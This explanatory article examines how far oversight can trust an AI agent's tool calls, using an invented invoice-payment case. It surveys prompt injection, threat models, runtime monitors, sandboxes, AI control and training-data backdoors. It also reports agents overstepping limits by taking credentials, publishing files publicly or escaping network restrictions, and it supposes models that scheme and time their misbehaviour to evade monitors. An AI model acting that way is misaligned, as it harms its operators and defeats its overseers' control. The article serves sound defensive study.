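# Whether oversight should trust an AI agent's own choice of actions

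## How an agent acts and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs cause actions. A tool is any operation a program can carry out on request, such as searching the web, reading a mailbox, editing a file or moving money. A chatbot's error is text that a person still has to act on, but an agent's error may already be a sent email or a bank transfer by the time anyone looks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists this delegated authority to act among the ways agent security differs from chatbot security. It also lists the memories and unfinished plans that agents carry from step to step, and the web pages, emails and PDFs they read, any of which may contain text that somebody wrote for the agent and not for its user.

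People use the word "agent" loosely. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, applies it to assistants that connect to other services, programs that browse the open web and programs that write software. The brief notes that the right controls differ for each. The underlying loop is much the same in all three.

### The loop

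The model itself only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, puts it flatly: the model "never runs anything on its own". Ordinary software does the running, in this order:

1. The software sends the model the user's request, together with a list of the available tools and the kind of input each one accepts.
2. The model replies either with a final answer or with a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with given arguments. An argument is a value such as a recipient, an amount or a file name.
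3. The software runs the tool.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, or until something else, such as a limit on length, ends it.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents the model's output at each turn as a pair, (*f*, *args*), where *f* is the name of the tool and *args* are its arguments, or as the empty set when the model calls no tool. That output depends on the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the history of earlier calls and results, and any outside content the agent has fetched. The agent should obey the operator and the user, but not the outside content. However, all four reach the model as text in one conversation, and the paper starts from the premise that current models often fail to keep them apart.

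A tool call is only a proposal, so the software can refuse it between steps 2 and 3. This is true when the company deploying the agent runs the tools. But Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the deploying company usually sees those calls only after they have run.

Nobody can inspect an agent's whole sequence of tool calls in advance. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that, unlike in a conventional program, the order of the calls is not fixed beforehand. It emerges as the agent reads, and some of what the agent reads comes from strangers.

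### An invoice to pay

Suppose (the case is invented) that the office manager of a small firm gives an assistant the instruction "pay the invoice in this email". The assistant can read the mailbox, open web pages, run short programs, consult the firm's list of suppliers, make bank payments, send email and pass jobs to other agents. It reads the email, finds a PDF from a printing company, and a few turns later proposes this:

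`make_payment(payee="Harlow Print", account="...7733", amount=1840.00)`

The manager's instruction was six words long. It named no payee, no account and no sum, and the assistant supplied all of them. Along the way it made several kinds of choice:

- Which tools to use. It could have paid at once, or looked Harlow Print up in the supplier list first, or written back to ask.
- Whom to pay, into which account, and how much. The PDF might show a subtotal, a total with tax and an overdue balance from last month.
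- Which addresses to open. The email has a "view invoice online" link, and merely opening a link sends a request to whoever runs the site.
- What code to write, if it decides to extract the figures from the PDF with a small program.
- What work to hand on. It might ask a second agent to "settle the Harlow account", which is already a slightly different job from the one it received.
- Whether it has permission. Does "pay the invoice" cover a late fee, or a payment that is three times the usual size?
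- When to stop. After an error message from the bank it can try again, try another way, or give up and report.

These choices can go wrong independently of one another. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives two banking examples. In the first, a user wants to move a refund into savings, but an attacker's text makes the agent call a bill-paying tool instead of the transfer tool. In the second, the user wants to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. The agent picks the right tool and the right colleague, but a forged "correction" to the dinner's total gives it the wrong amount. A check that covered only the choice of tool would allow the second payment.

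### Four ways for the payment to go wrong

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software, and its auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. Any of these could make the invoice task go wrong.

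An overeager agent understands the goal but goes too far in pursuing it. The bank rejects the £1,840 payment to Harlow Print because it exceeds the assistant's limit, so the assistant finds the finance director's login in a shared folder and pays with that. Harlow Print gets the right money on time, but nobody authorised the assistant to use the login. Anthropic has had similar incidents. In one, an agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another, in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Such cases are hard to spot because each step looks like sensible problem-solving.

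An agent makes an honest mistake when it misreads the facts. The supplier list contains both Harlow Print and Harlow Printing Supplies, for example, and the assistant pays the wrong one. In a similar case from Anthropic's post, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the closest matching name on a shared cluster, which could have been someone else's.

In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. In the invented case, a line of white type on the PDF directs any AI system handling the invoice to pay a different account. Some writers, including the Frontier Model Forum, also speak of "direct" injection, where the attacker is the person typing to the agent, but when the user is honest, the concern is planted instructions. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) includes the record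 of a very similar test, in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill whose text contains an order to send $50 to another account first. That agent recognised a probable injection and asked the user whom it should pay. However, Ying and colleagues found that agents that can identify an injection when asked about it may still act on it in the middle of a task.

Attackers have also tried prompt injection outside tests. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. In October 2026, the email security company Sublime Security reported an invoice fraud campaign that included injected text meant for email agents (*Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*).

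A misaligned model acts against what its operators want because of its own dispositions, with no outsider involved. For example, the assistant pays Harlow Print correctly, then writes a second invoice itself and pays it to a company that rents out computing power, to keep a copy of itself running. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice, though it tests each release for this.

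These causes are less distinct than the list suggests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, classes every harmful action that no one asked for as "model misbehavior", whether the model made a mistake or found a clever way around a restriction. It also adds a cause missing from the earlier list, the user who asks for something harmful. Anthropic expects the mix of causes to change as models improve, because stronger models make fewer errors, such as misreading a situation, but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

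Fraud can make it hard to tell an agent's mistake from a prompt injection. In early August 2026, Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails that impersonated company executives and asked staff in accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000 each against a forged invoice. The emails included a forged conversation between the two firms' leaders. An agent told by its user to pay the invoice in such an email would lose the money by following the user's instructions, without being hijacked. Injections are also becoming more like fraud. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective ones now resemble the social engineering that con artists use on employees more than a crude order to ignore previous instructions.

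For Anthropic, the cause hardly matters when deciding whether to allow an action, since the remedy in all four cases is to block it. This is right about that decision, because a payment to the wrong account does the same damage whatever caused it. But the cause matters a great deal when someone decides which evidence a check may rely on. Asking the assistant to explain its choice of payee is a reasonable way to uncover a mix-up between two Harlows, but a poor way to uncover a planted instruction that the assistant has accepted as genuine, and it is worse than useless against a model that intends to deceive.

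### Source and sink

OpenAI applies an older idea from security engineering to such failures in agents. An attacker needs a source, meaning some way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous under that influence. In the invoice case, the email is a source and the payment tool is a sink. The web browser can be both, because pages bring in outside text and requests to pages can carry private information out.

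An attack requires both a source and a sink. An assistant that reads strangers' invoices but can only summarise them for the manager has a source and no payment sink, so the white text in the PDF can at worst produce a misleading summary. An assistant that pays only from a list the manager typed in has the sink without that source. Muruaga concludes that an agent's authority matters as much as the model's resistance to manipulation, because an agent that cannot send documents outside cannot leak them, whatever text it reads.

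A well-known rule of thumb builds on the same idea by warning against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The Frontier Model Forum cites this combination by its popular name, the "lethal trifecta". The rule concerns data theft, but stealing money requires only the last two, because the assistant can pay the wrong account without access to private data.

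The scheme assumes an attacker, and half of it is useful only if there is one. If the firm screens out every hostile email, it prevents prompt injection but does nothing about an assistant that is overeager, mistaken or misaligned. A limit on the payment tool helps in all of these cases. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie successfully, so separate software caps the refunds each customer can receive.

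### Where a check can sit

The loop offers three places for a check: on what the agent reads, on what it proposes, and on what its environment permits.

A check on reading examines outside content before or as it reaches the model. In auto mode, a scanner checks the results of tool calls and adds a warning for the model if something resembles an attempt to take over the agent. That might well catch the white type on the PDF. OpenAI doubts that such filters can be relied on, because fully developed attacks usually get past them. When an injection reads like ordinary business correspondence, detecting it is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to expose one. A scanner for planted instructions would also find nothing if a forged invoice contained no instructions for an AI, or if an overeager assistant was handling a genuine invoice.

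A check on proposals takes place after the agent makes a tool call and before the call runs. The check may be a runtime monitor (program code that allows or denies each call by fixed rules) or a reviewer (a person or a second model that judges the action). Ying and colleagues place a separate component there that receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and a cleaned-up record of earlier steps, but not the raw email. It tests in turn whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments fit what the user specified or the task has established. All four causes end in a tool call, so a check at this point could catch any of them. The difficulty is knowing what the user wanted. For example, "Pay the invoice in this email" contains no account number to compare with the one in the proposal. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation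 in auto mode, where the reviewer is not given tool results either and so cannot tell whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up.

A check on the environment limits what any call can achieve. The usual check is a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. Anthropic distinguishes limiting what an agent can do in this way from supervising what it does. A password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether a user, a model or an attacker caused the problem. For the printing bill, the equivalent is a bank account that pays only approved suppliers and no more than £2,000 a day. Such limits do not depend on anyone's judgement in the moment, but they also apply regardless of the task, so a payment of £1,840 to Harlow Printing Supplies, which is on the approved list, goes through.

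So a firm could install all three and still rely on the model's reading of a PDF to choose between two Harlows. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security claims to hold, and they try to keep it small. For one agent design, Muruaga includes the service that verifies identities, the components that decide on and enforce permissions, the signed policy, the approval service and the audit log, but expressly excludes the model's outputs. Muruaga also acknowledges that the design does not validate every argument or judge whether a permitted action is the right one. If the firm claims that its money goes only to the suppliers it owes, and only the model connects this invoice to that account, then the model is part of the trusted computing base for that claim, even if the architecture diagram leaves it out.

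No firm will check everything its AI agent does. An agent that needed independent confirmation for each search and each file it opened would save nobody any time, and some of its choices can do little harm. Operators therefore have to decide which choices to leave unchecked, and on what grounds. A choice might go unchecked because a mistake is easy to undo, because a later safeguard limits the damage, or because the model nearly always chooses correctly. The last reason is much weaker where an attacker can choose the situation the model faces.

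## What different defences assume about the model

The firm that relied on a model to match an invoice to a bank account had put the model inside its trusted computing base without deciding to. Researchers who publish defences for agents usually make that decision openly in a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what the attacker can do and which components the defender trusts. They disagree widely about whether to trust the language model. Some trust it to do its job, as they trust the operating system, and others treat it like a program written by a stranger. As a result, two defences can score equally well against prompt injection even though only one would also stop a misaligned model.

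### Five threat models

Of these defences, *AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) places the most trust in the model. The defence, built at ByteDance, turns the record of an agent's run into a graph of what influenced each tool call, then applies security rules to the graph before the call runs. The paper assumes that the attacker writes the emails and web pages the agent reads, and that the model itself is "pre-trained and trusted". It excludes attacks on the model, such as poisoned training data. The graph can also include the agent's own stated thoughts, which makes sense only if the model is honest. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material agents work with, the defence cut attack success to 3% and reduced the agent's usefulness by about 1%.

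Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, call the model "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it does not set out to defy the user but may mistake a stranger's text for an order. Their defence finds the text that steered a tool call by reading the model's attention weights, internal numbers that indicate how strongly each part of the input influences the output. It then checks whether whoever supplied that text had the authority to steer the call. The call goes ahead if no outside instruction steered it. The defence would therefore allow an overeager assistant to pay with the finance director's login on its own initiative.

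Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, study an agent that people direct through instant messages and extend with third-party plugins. They trust the hardware, the operating system, the agent's core software and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and they leave tampering with the weights out of scope. But they worry that an untampered model can also go wrong, and in one of their case studies an agent causes an outage without an attacker.

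Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, moves the trust boundary so that the tools and the software that runs them are inside it and the model is outside, as "an untrusted parser and planner". A runtime monitor compares the values in each call with limits that the operator wrote. This check does not depend on why the model made the call, so it treats a hijacked model and one with poisoned weights alike. It works only if the model did not help set the limits, so Mellafe Zuvic forbids taking any part of them from a model's output, even for a draft prepared in advance.

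*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2027) distrusts the planner, the model that proposes tool calls, and every argument it fills in. The threat model includes errors that need no attacker, such as a wrong value copied from a legitimate but outdated company directory, but excludes attacks on the choice of tool. One of the trusted components works out what the user authorised, and in the prototype that component is also a language model. The design has therefore moved its trust from one model to another, though there is good reason to trust the second model more, because it has a narrower job and never sees the documents the planner reads.

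The table counts a cause as covered if the defence could stop at least some of the harmful calls that result from it.

| Threat model | Inside the trusted base | Outside it | Causes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The model; tools that behave as specified | Emails, web pages and other content | Prompt injection |
| Gao and colleagues | The user; the model's honesty | Outside tools, databases and services | Prompt injection |
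| Deng and colleagues | Model weights, core agent software, operating system, hardware | Outside content, plugins, other users of a shared system | Prompt injection; some honest mistakes and overeager actions |
| Mellafe Zuvic | Agent software, tools, the operator's written limits | The model and every call it proposes | All four, if the call breaks a written limit |
| Ameur and colleagues | The checking software, hand-made directories, the component that extracts the user's intent | The planner, retrieved documents, tool results, every argument | Prompt injection and honest mistakes; the other two if they put a wrong value in a protected argument |

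Only Mellafe Zuvic expressly covers tampered training, which is missing from Anthropic's list of four causes.

The first two rows are closer to common practice than the last two. *CAITLYN* (2026) also puts the model in the trusted base. It describes this as the standard arrangement and cites two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and a well-known defence called CaMeL.

### Two meanings of "trusted"

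A threat model can consistently assume that nobody has tampered with a model's weights without assuming that the model's output is safe to run. A sound model may still produce a dangerous call after reading a hostile web page. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists the weights in the trusted computing base and, in the same passage, calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) explicitly assumes that the model is trustworthy but that the data it reads may compromise it during a run.

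Calling a model "untrusted" can likewise overstate what a defence covers. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) treats the model as "completely untrusted" on the grounds that someone can trick it, just as someone can trick a computer user into installing malware. It considers only outside attackers, who work through messages, files, websites and add-ons. A defender who plans only for this danger may still leave the model with powers that a dishonest model could misuse, even if they would be safe with a merely gullible one.

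*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, goes further. It assumes nothing about the model's behaviour, so it leaves open whether the model is misaligned or has a backdoor. It also treats the model as a possible attacker of the checking software, which must withstand hostile requests as an operating system withstands a hostile program. For the invoice assistant, this means asking whether it could edit the supplier list as well as whether it could pay someone not on it.

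But even a monitor that never fails enforces only the rules it has. The same paper concedes that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what the user wanted. A list of approved suppliers, for example, still lets the wrong Harlow through, however little its designer trusted the model.

### Planning for a model that works against its operators

The field of AI control starts from the possibility that alignment, the effort to give a model the right dispositions, has failed. In Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind put the question as "How can we mitigate harm anyway?"

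Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026), in *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for agents that work on its own systems. They assume that one or more of the company's most capable models is an adversary, that every copy of such a model shares the same harmful goal, and that the copies cooperate and try to avoid detection. They don't believe this describes today's models, which they call neither strategic nor egregiously misaligned, and they know of no natural example of an AI coherently pursuing the goals they list. They make the assumption to find out which protections would still hold if it were true. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, compare the approach to that of a driving instructor who trusts the student but has a second set of brakes.

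Companies already face a version of this problem with employees. Someone who maintains the payment system needs access to it, so the company has to monitor what they do and be ready to respond. Phuong and colleagues borrow many of the same measures, but point out that malicious insiders usually make up less than 0.1% of a workforce. If a single misaligned model runs all of a company's agents, nearly all of those agents could be misaligned.

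An operator who distrusts a model only because someone might hijack it can rely on several defences that fail against a misaligned model. The most obvious is clean input, since a misaligned assistant would be just as dangerous working from a list of suppliers that the manager typed in. Provenance, the record of where each value came from, is also much less useful. Every supplier on that list came from the manager, but the assistant could still do harm by choosing which one to pay and when.

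An outside attacker and a misaligned model also differ in their control over timing. The person who hides an instruction in an invoice usually can't see how the firm works, and the instruction takes effect, if at all, when the agent happens to read it. A misaligned model could choose when to act. It might pay two hundred small invoices correctly and misbehave on the first large one, or behave well whenever the situation looked like a test. It could also respond to the checks, since it can read which of its actions were refused. A good record is therefore decent evidence that a model is competent, but weaker evidence about what it would do in a situation it had been waiting for.

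The choice of reviewer also depends on the threat. If the agent may have been hijacked, a second copy of the same model is a sensible reviewer, provided it hasn't read the invoice. But if the model itself is misaligned, a second copy may have the same dispositions. A commenter on OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents* raised this objection to the company's use of its latest model to watch its agents, saying that a scheming model might decide not to report itself. Phuong and colleagues would rather use weaker models that they judge incapable of dangerous scheming. They expect these to fall behind the models they watch. Operators might then have to use the untrusted model to review itself, which would require safeguards against collusion that nobody has yet developed.

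Defenders also have advantages over a model that no employer has over its staff. They can read its written reasoning, reset its memory and rerun an incident under different conditions to see what it does. Phuong and colleagues say that some of their more advanced measures would be unnecessary if models' reasoning were sure to stay as readable as it is now.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) takes distrust of the model to its limit by treating the model itself as the opponent. It assumes that the model has superhuman ability and fully knows the security rules and how the software checks them, but cannot access that software. It concludes that neither alignment training nor a second model acting as judge is enough, and that only mathematical or cryptographic isolation will work. That conclusion is reasonable for such an opponent, but it is a poor guide for a small firm deciding how to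 spend its money on securing an invoice assistant.

### The case for trusting the model

Trusting the model makes a defence much easier to reason about. If the model is honest, harm has to come through somebody else's text, which arrives at places the defender can list. *CAITLYN*, for instance, inspects outside content where it enters the agent's context. To argue that the agent is safe, the defender then has to cover those places. If the model may be hostile, the defender has to cover everything it could do with its tools, in any order.

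Some researchers have managed this for limited claims. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the agent submits its actions as programs in the language Scala. The compiler, which is part of the trusted base, rejects programs that could send classified data to an unauthorised destination, even if the model is actively helping the attacker. This is a stronger guarantee than anything that depends on the model's honesty, but it covers only where data may go and which powers a program may use. The firm couldn't use it to check whether Harlow Print or Harlow Printing Supplies sent the bill. The design also allows a trusted second model, run locally, to process the classified material.

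Distrusting the agent also costs money and blocks legitimate work. Phuong and colleagues expect to need more expensive measures as models improve, and expect control to become infeasible for a vastly superintelligent system. In one test by Ameur and colleagues, which focused on the addresses that database queries go to, the strict version of their software allowed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests. A firm that saw half its assistant's legitimate work blocked would probably soon turn the protection off. Asking the user about unclear cases raised the number allowed to 28. These results can't be directly compared with the loss of about 1% that Wang and colleagues reported, because that figure comes from a different test.

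Deliberate misbehaviour is also rare. According to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of internal coding runs over about five months. Around 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming. Shah and Flynn report that Google DeepMind analysed a million coding tasks and found that most flagged events did not stem from adversarial intent. Often the agent had misread the task or been too eager to finish it.

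These figures are good evidence that operators should work next on mistakes and overeager actions, but much weaker evidence that misaligned models are rare. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which for 20 million runs is about one in seven million. But the rule assumes that every run had the same chance of showing the problem and that the monitor would have recognised it. A model that schemes only when it expects to succeed would break the first assumption, and it could go five months without a top-level alert, as could a model that never schemes. A model that hid its reasons well would break the second.

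### The case against

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for security arguments that hold whichever model is in use. Apart from any fear of scheming, this has practical appeal because operators change models often. A firm that relies on one model's good character has to establish that character again with every upgrade, whereas a payment limit still applies when the model changes.

The paper also argues that training models to resist manipulation has a poor record. Researchers spent years hardening image classifiers, but attackers kept getting through, and the same has happened with language models. The paper accepts that such training substantially reduces successful attacks, but objects to relying on it alone when the model that might be fooled also decides what it is allowed to do.

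A capable enough agent might also get around external limits. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests got past their network restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, with no outsider directing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the restrictions were incomplete, because a shared service could make internet requests on the agents' behalf. This diagnosis is fair, but the same could be said after any escape, since an escape shows that something was incomplete. It supports building better limits without showing that anyone can build complete ones around a large system with many shared parts.

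#### Tampered training

Trusting a model's weights also assumes that nobody interfered with its training. An outsider who slips examples into the training data may be able to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger, such as a name or phrase, appears. To try to catch this before using the data, a cautious developer might train a test model on a suspicious batch and see whether it behaves oddly.

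Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that such a test can give a false all-clear. In their main experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then mixed the 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

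Harmless data unexpectedly strengthened the hidden behaviour rather than diluting it. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the proportions, the effect was greatest with 30% tainted lists and disappeared when the lists were all tainted or all clean.

They explain this by what the training data lets a model distinguish, and support the explanation with a simple regression model. In the tainted lists, the task of continuing a list of numbers always occurs together with the name Michael, so the model could link German to either. Training on those lists alone tends to link German to the task, so the model still answers in English when an ordinary question mentions Michael. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which rules out the task and leaves the name.

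German is harmless, but the effect extended to worse traits. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of gaming a grading test, under a special prompt that asked for that behaviour. When they added clean examples under a normal prompt, the rate of misaligned answers under the special prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. The rate under the normal prompt did not change, so testing the model only with that prompt would have missed the increase.

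The experiments show that a developer can't establish that a batch of data is safe by testing it apart from the rest of the training set. They don't show that anyone has put a backdoor in a commercial agent. The models were small, with about four and eight billion parameters, and the researchers measured answers to questions, not tool calls. Tainted data can also have an effect by itself, since the smaller model learned to answer in German from tainted lists alone when there were 100,000 of them.

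Tampering is hard to rule out by examining the finished model. Mellafe Zuvic notes that scanning and safer file formats address part of the danger from malicious code packed into a model's files, but that detecting a backdoor in the weights remains an open research problem. *AI Integrity* (2026) accepts that developers may never be certain a model is intact, so it recommends AI control rather than permanent trust in a model that passed an evaluation before release.

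How risky it is to trust a model's weights depends on who could have influenced its training data. A firm that rents a major developer's model can do little but hope that the developer guarded its data. A firm that further trains its own assistant on ten years of old email is assuming much more when it trusts the weights, because every stranger who wrote to it in that time has contributed to the training data.

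### Whether blocking makes the cause irrelevant

Many others share Anthropic's position that the defence against all four causes is to block the action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* aims to prevent forbidden actions whatever their cause. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends watching what the agent does even when the danger comes from outside it. The argument is sound when a single call is visibly harmful, such as a payment to an account not on the manager's list.

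It is less convincing when no single call looks wrong. Suppose that on Monday an email arrives saying that Harlow Print has changed banks, and the assistant updates the supplier list, as it has done for other suppliers. On Thursday it pays Harlow Print's invoice using the account on the list. Both actions are routine bookkeeping. If the email was fraudulent, the firm has lost £1,840, and Thursday's check approved the payment because the account was on the approved list. Mellafe Zuvic's rule about where limits come from addresses this danger, but to apply it, the firm has to treat Monday's routine-looking edit as a security decision.

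Deng and colleagues describe a similar sequence that involved no fraud. A user asked their agent for a basic security check. The agent inspected the system, changed the firewall without authorisation, restarted services improperly, and finally made the system inaccessible. They describe the individual calls as "locally justifiable", so someone reviewing them one at a time might well have approved each.

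Reviewing every call more strictly interrupts more harmless work. Suppose a reviewer wrongly blocks one harmless call in a hundred, and its errors are independent. A harmless run of a hundred calls then has a 63% chance of at least one interruption, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. If the threshold for blocking were low enough that ordinary-looking steps triggered it, the reviewer would interrupt nearly every long job.

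Defenders have instead tried to judge more than one call at a time. Anthropic's auto mode treats a chain of joined commands as one action, and if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the reviewer judges the program. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) deals with cases such as a destructive command that reaches an agent in pieces over three turns. Its defence condenses the evidence from the whole run before the agent produces each new action. The tests in *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) include tasks whose harm comes from combining individually plausible steps. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* gives a monitor credit for stopping a run at any point between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. That is a sensible way to score a monitor, though in the supplier case it is debatable whether Monday's edit counts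 as a commitment.

When harm can be spread out like this, its cause matters again because it affects how far a defender has to look. An agent that drifts into trouble usually leaves all the evidence in one run, and asking the user to confirm the task partway through may be enough to stop it. An injected instruction has a source that someone can find and remove. A misaligned model could keep each run harmless, and Phuong and colleagues worry that many copies of an agent could divide up a series of steps that are each harmless alone. Reviewing a whole run would not reveal this. The defender would need limits that add up across runs, such as a monthly cap on changes to supplier accounts, or some way to see the model's reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that if a model's actions look harmless but its reasoning reveals its intent, only a check that reads the reasoning will catch it.

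What should happen after a block also depends on the cause. Claude Code's auto mode gives a refused agent the reason, lets it look for a safer way to do the job, and calls in a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. This works well for an assistant that confused two Harlows, since it will probably get the next attempt right. If the refused payment came from a backdoor or from the model's own aims, the model will still have the backdoor or those aims on the next attempt, and the operator has to consider taking it out of service.

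## Choosing tools and making a plan

Someone who reviews the payment to Harlow Print on its own has to guess whether the task required it. The reviewer has less to guess if the software fixed the plan before the assistant opened the email: read one message, open one attachment and make one payment. Any other tool call is then outside the plan, regardless of why the model proposed it.

### Fixing the plan in advance

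Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this design plan-then-execute. A model turns the user's request into a list of tool calls before it reads any outside content, and the agent then keeps to the list. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, John Doe. The first call in the plan reads the calendar, and the second writes an email to John Doe's address, with a blank for the body. An instruction that a stranger has put in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says. The plan also gives no protection against hostile text in the request itself, such as text the user pasted from a website.

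For the invoice, a fixed plan would block a hidden order to edit the supplier list or make a second payment. But the account number and the amount come from the PDF, which the assistant reads after making the plan, so the white text could still redirect the one payment the plan allows.

The ordinary agent loop, which researchers call ReAct, has no such list, so everything the model has read can influence its next call. One compromise is to have the model write a plan and trust it to follow the plan inside the ordinary loop, but what it reads can still influence its calls there.

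Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this compromise with three models on four benchmarks. They counted a run as faithful if every checkable step of the plan appeared in the declared order, even with extra actions in between. On three of the benchmarks, 12% to 45% of runs were faithful, depending on the model. On the fourth, WebArena, which consists of tasks on websites, 42% to 68% were. Runs with long plans were the least faithful, and in a simulated household almost no run with a plan of eight or more steps followed it.

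Nobody was attacking these agents, and leaving a plan can be sensible when a web page differs from what was predicted. But an operator who wants the plan to act as a security limit can't rely on the model to follow it. Oota and colleagues also had ordinary software control the order of execution, and success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 92%. The method that did best there carries out several plans and keeps the best result, which a firm can't do with bank payments.

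### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys strangers

A fixed plan limits which calls the agent makes, but judging whether such an agent is secure still requires a definition of security. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives one and proves which designs meet it. In the agents Dongol studies, a trusted planner writes the plan from the user's request and trusted software runs it. The language model does the steps that need language, such as summarising an email. Every tool call and every read of outside content goes through a runtime monitor, which tracks, among other things, which tools the agent may still use.

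The classical standard in computer security is noninterference, which requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on the user's secrets. This is too strict for useful agents. An assistant that answers meeting requests by sending the user's free times to whoever asks would fail, because its replies depend on a private calendar, even though sending them is its job. Security engineers can write exceptions for information that an agent may release, but they would have to write new ones for each task.

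An assistant can obey an injection without causing a breach. For example, if a stranger's email orders the assistant to send the calendar and it obeys, the stranger learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed anyway.

Dongol therefore compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but has a model that never obeys outside content. Take two runs of an agent, *r*₁ and *r*₂, in which the user's secrets are *σ*₁ and *σ*₂. The runs leak the difference between those secrets if

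Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂) but Obs(*r*₁) ≠ Obs(*r*₂),

where Act is what the attacker sent and Obs is what the attacker saw. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever two of its runs leak the difference between *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, some two runs of the reference agent with the same secrets and the same starting memory leak it too. The idea comes from research on processors that run instructions before knowing whether they will need them, a habit behind the Spectre attacks on computer chips.

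The attacker is allowed to send the reference agent something different from what the real agent received. The calendar assistant therefore passes, because a genuine meeting request would make the reference agent send the same calendar. The assistant would fail if it also held a password-reset code and obeyed an order to include it, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

This freedom makes the definition too lenient in some cases. Suppose an agent tells a caller whether a guess at an account number is right. For any two possible numbers, some guess would tell them apart, so the reference agent leaks the difference between any two numbers. The real agent would then count as secure even if an injection made it send the entire number, although an honest run reveals only a yes or a no. Dongol also defines a stricter, "uniform" version that rejects this agent.

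### Withdrawing tools at the first outside read

In Dongol's simplest example, a user named Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. The plan doesn't include opening a web page, but the agent has a tool that can do so. If the email contains an instruction to open the attacker's web address with the account number attached, and the model follows it, the attacker's site receives the number. Relative security fails because the reference agent sends the attacker nothing, whatever the email contains.

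The remedy is a fence, a rule that the monitor withdraws certain tools as soon as the agent reads outside content. If the model then tries to open the attacker's page, the monitor blocks the attempt. Alice still gets her summary because her plan never needed the web.

The timing of the withdrawal is less obvious than it looks. Dongol tests three versions of an agent whose plan contains an explicit "lock" step that withdraws the sending tool:

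- The late version reads the stranger's email, reads a secret and then locks. An injected message can carry the secret out just before the lock.
- The middle version reads the email, locks and then reads the secret. That secret is safe, but the agent may have private data in memory from an earlier session, and an injected message can carry that out in the gap between the email and the lock.
- The early version locks before it reads the email, and this is the only one that is secure whatever the email says, as long as each injection is a single call.

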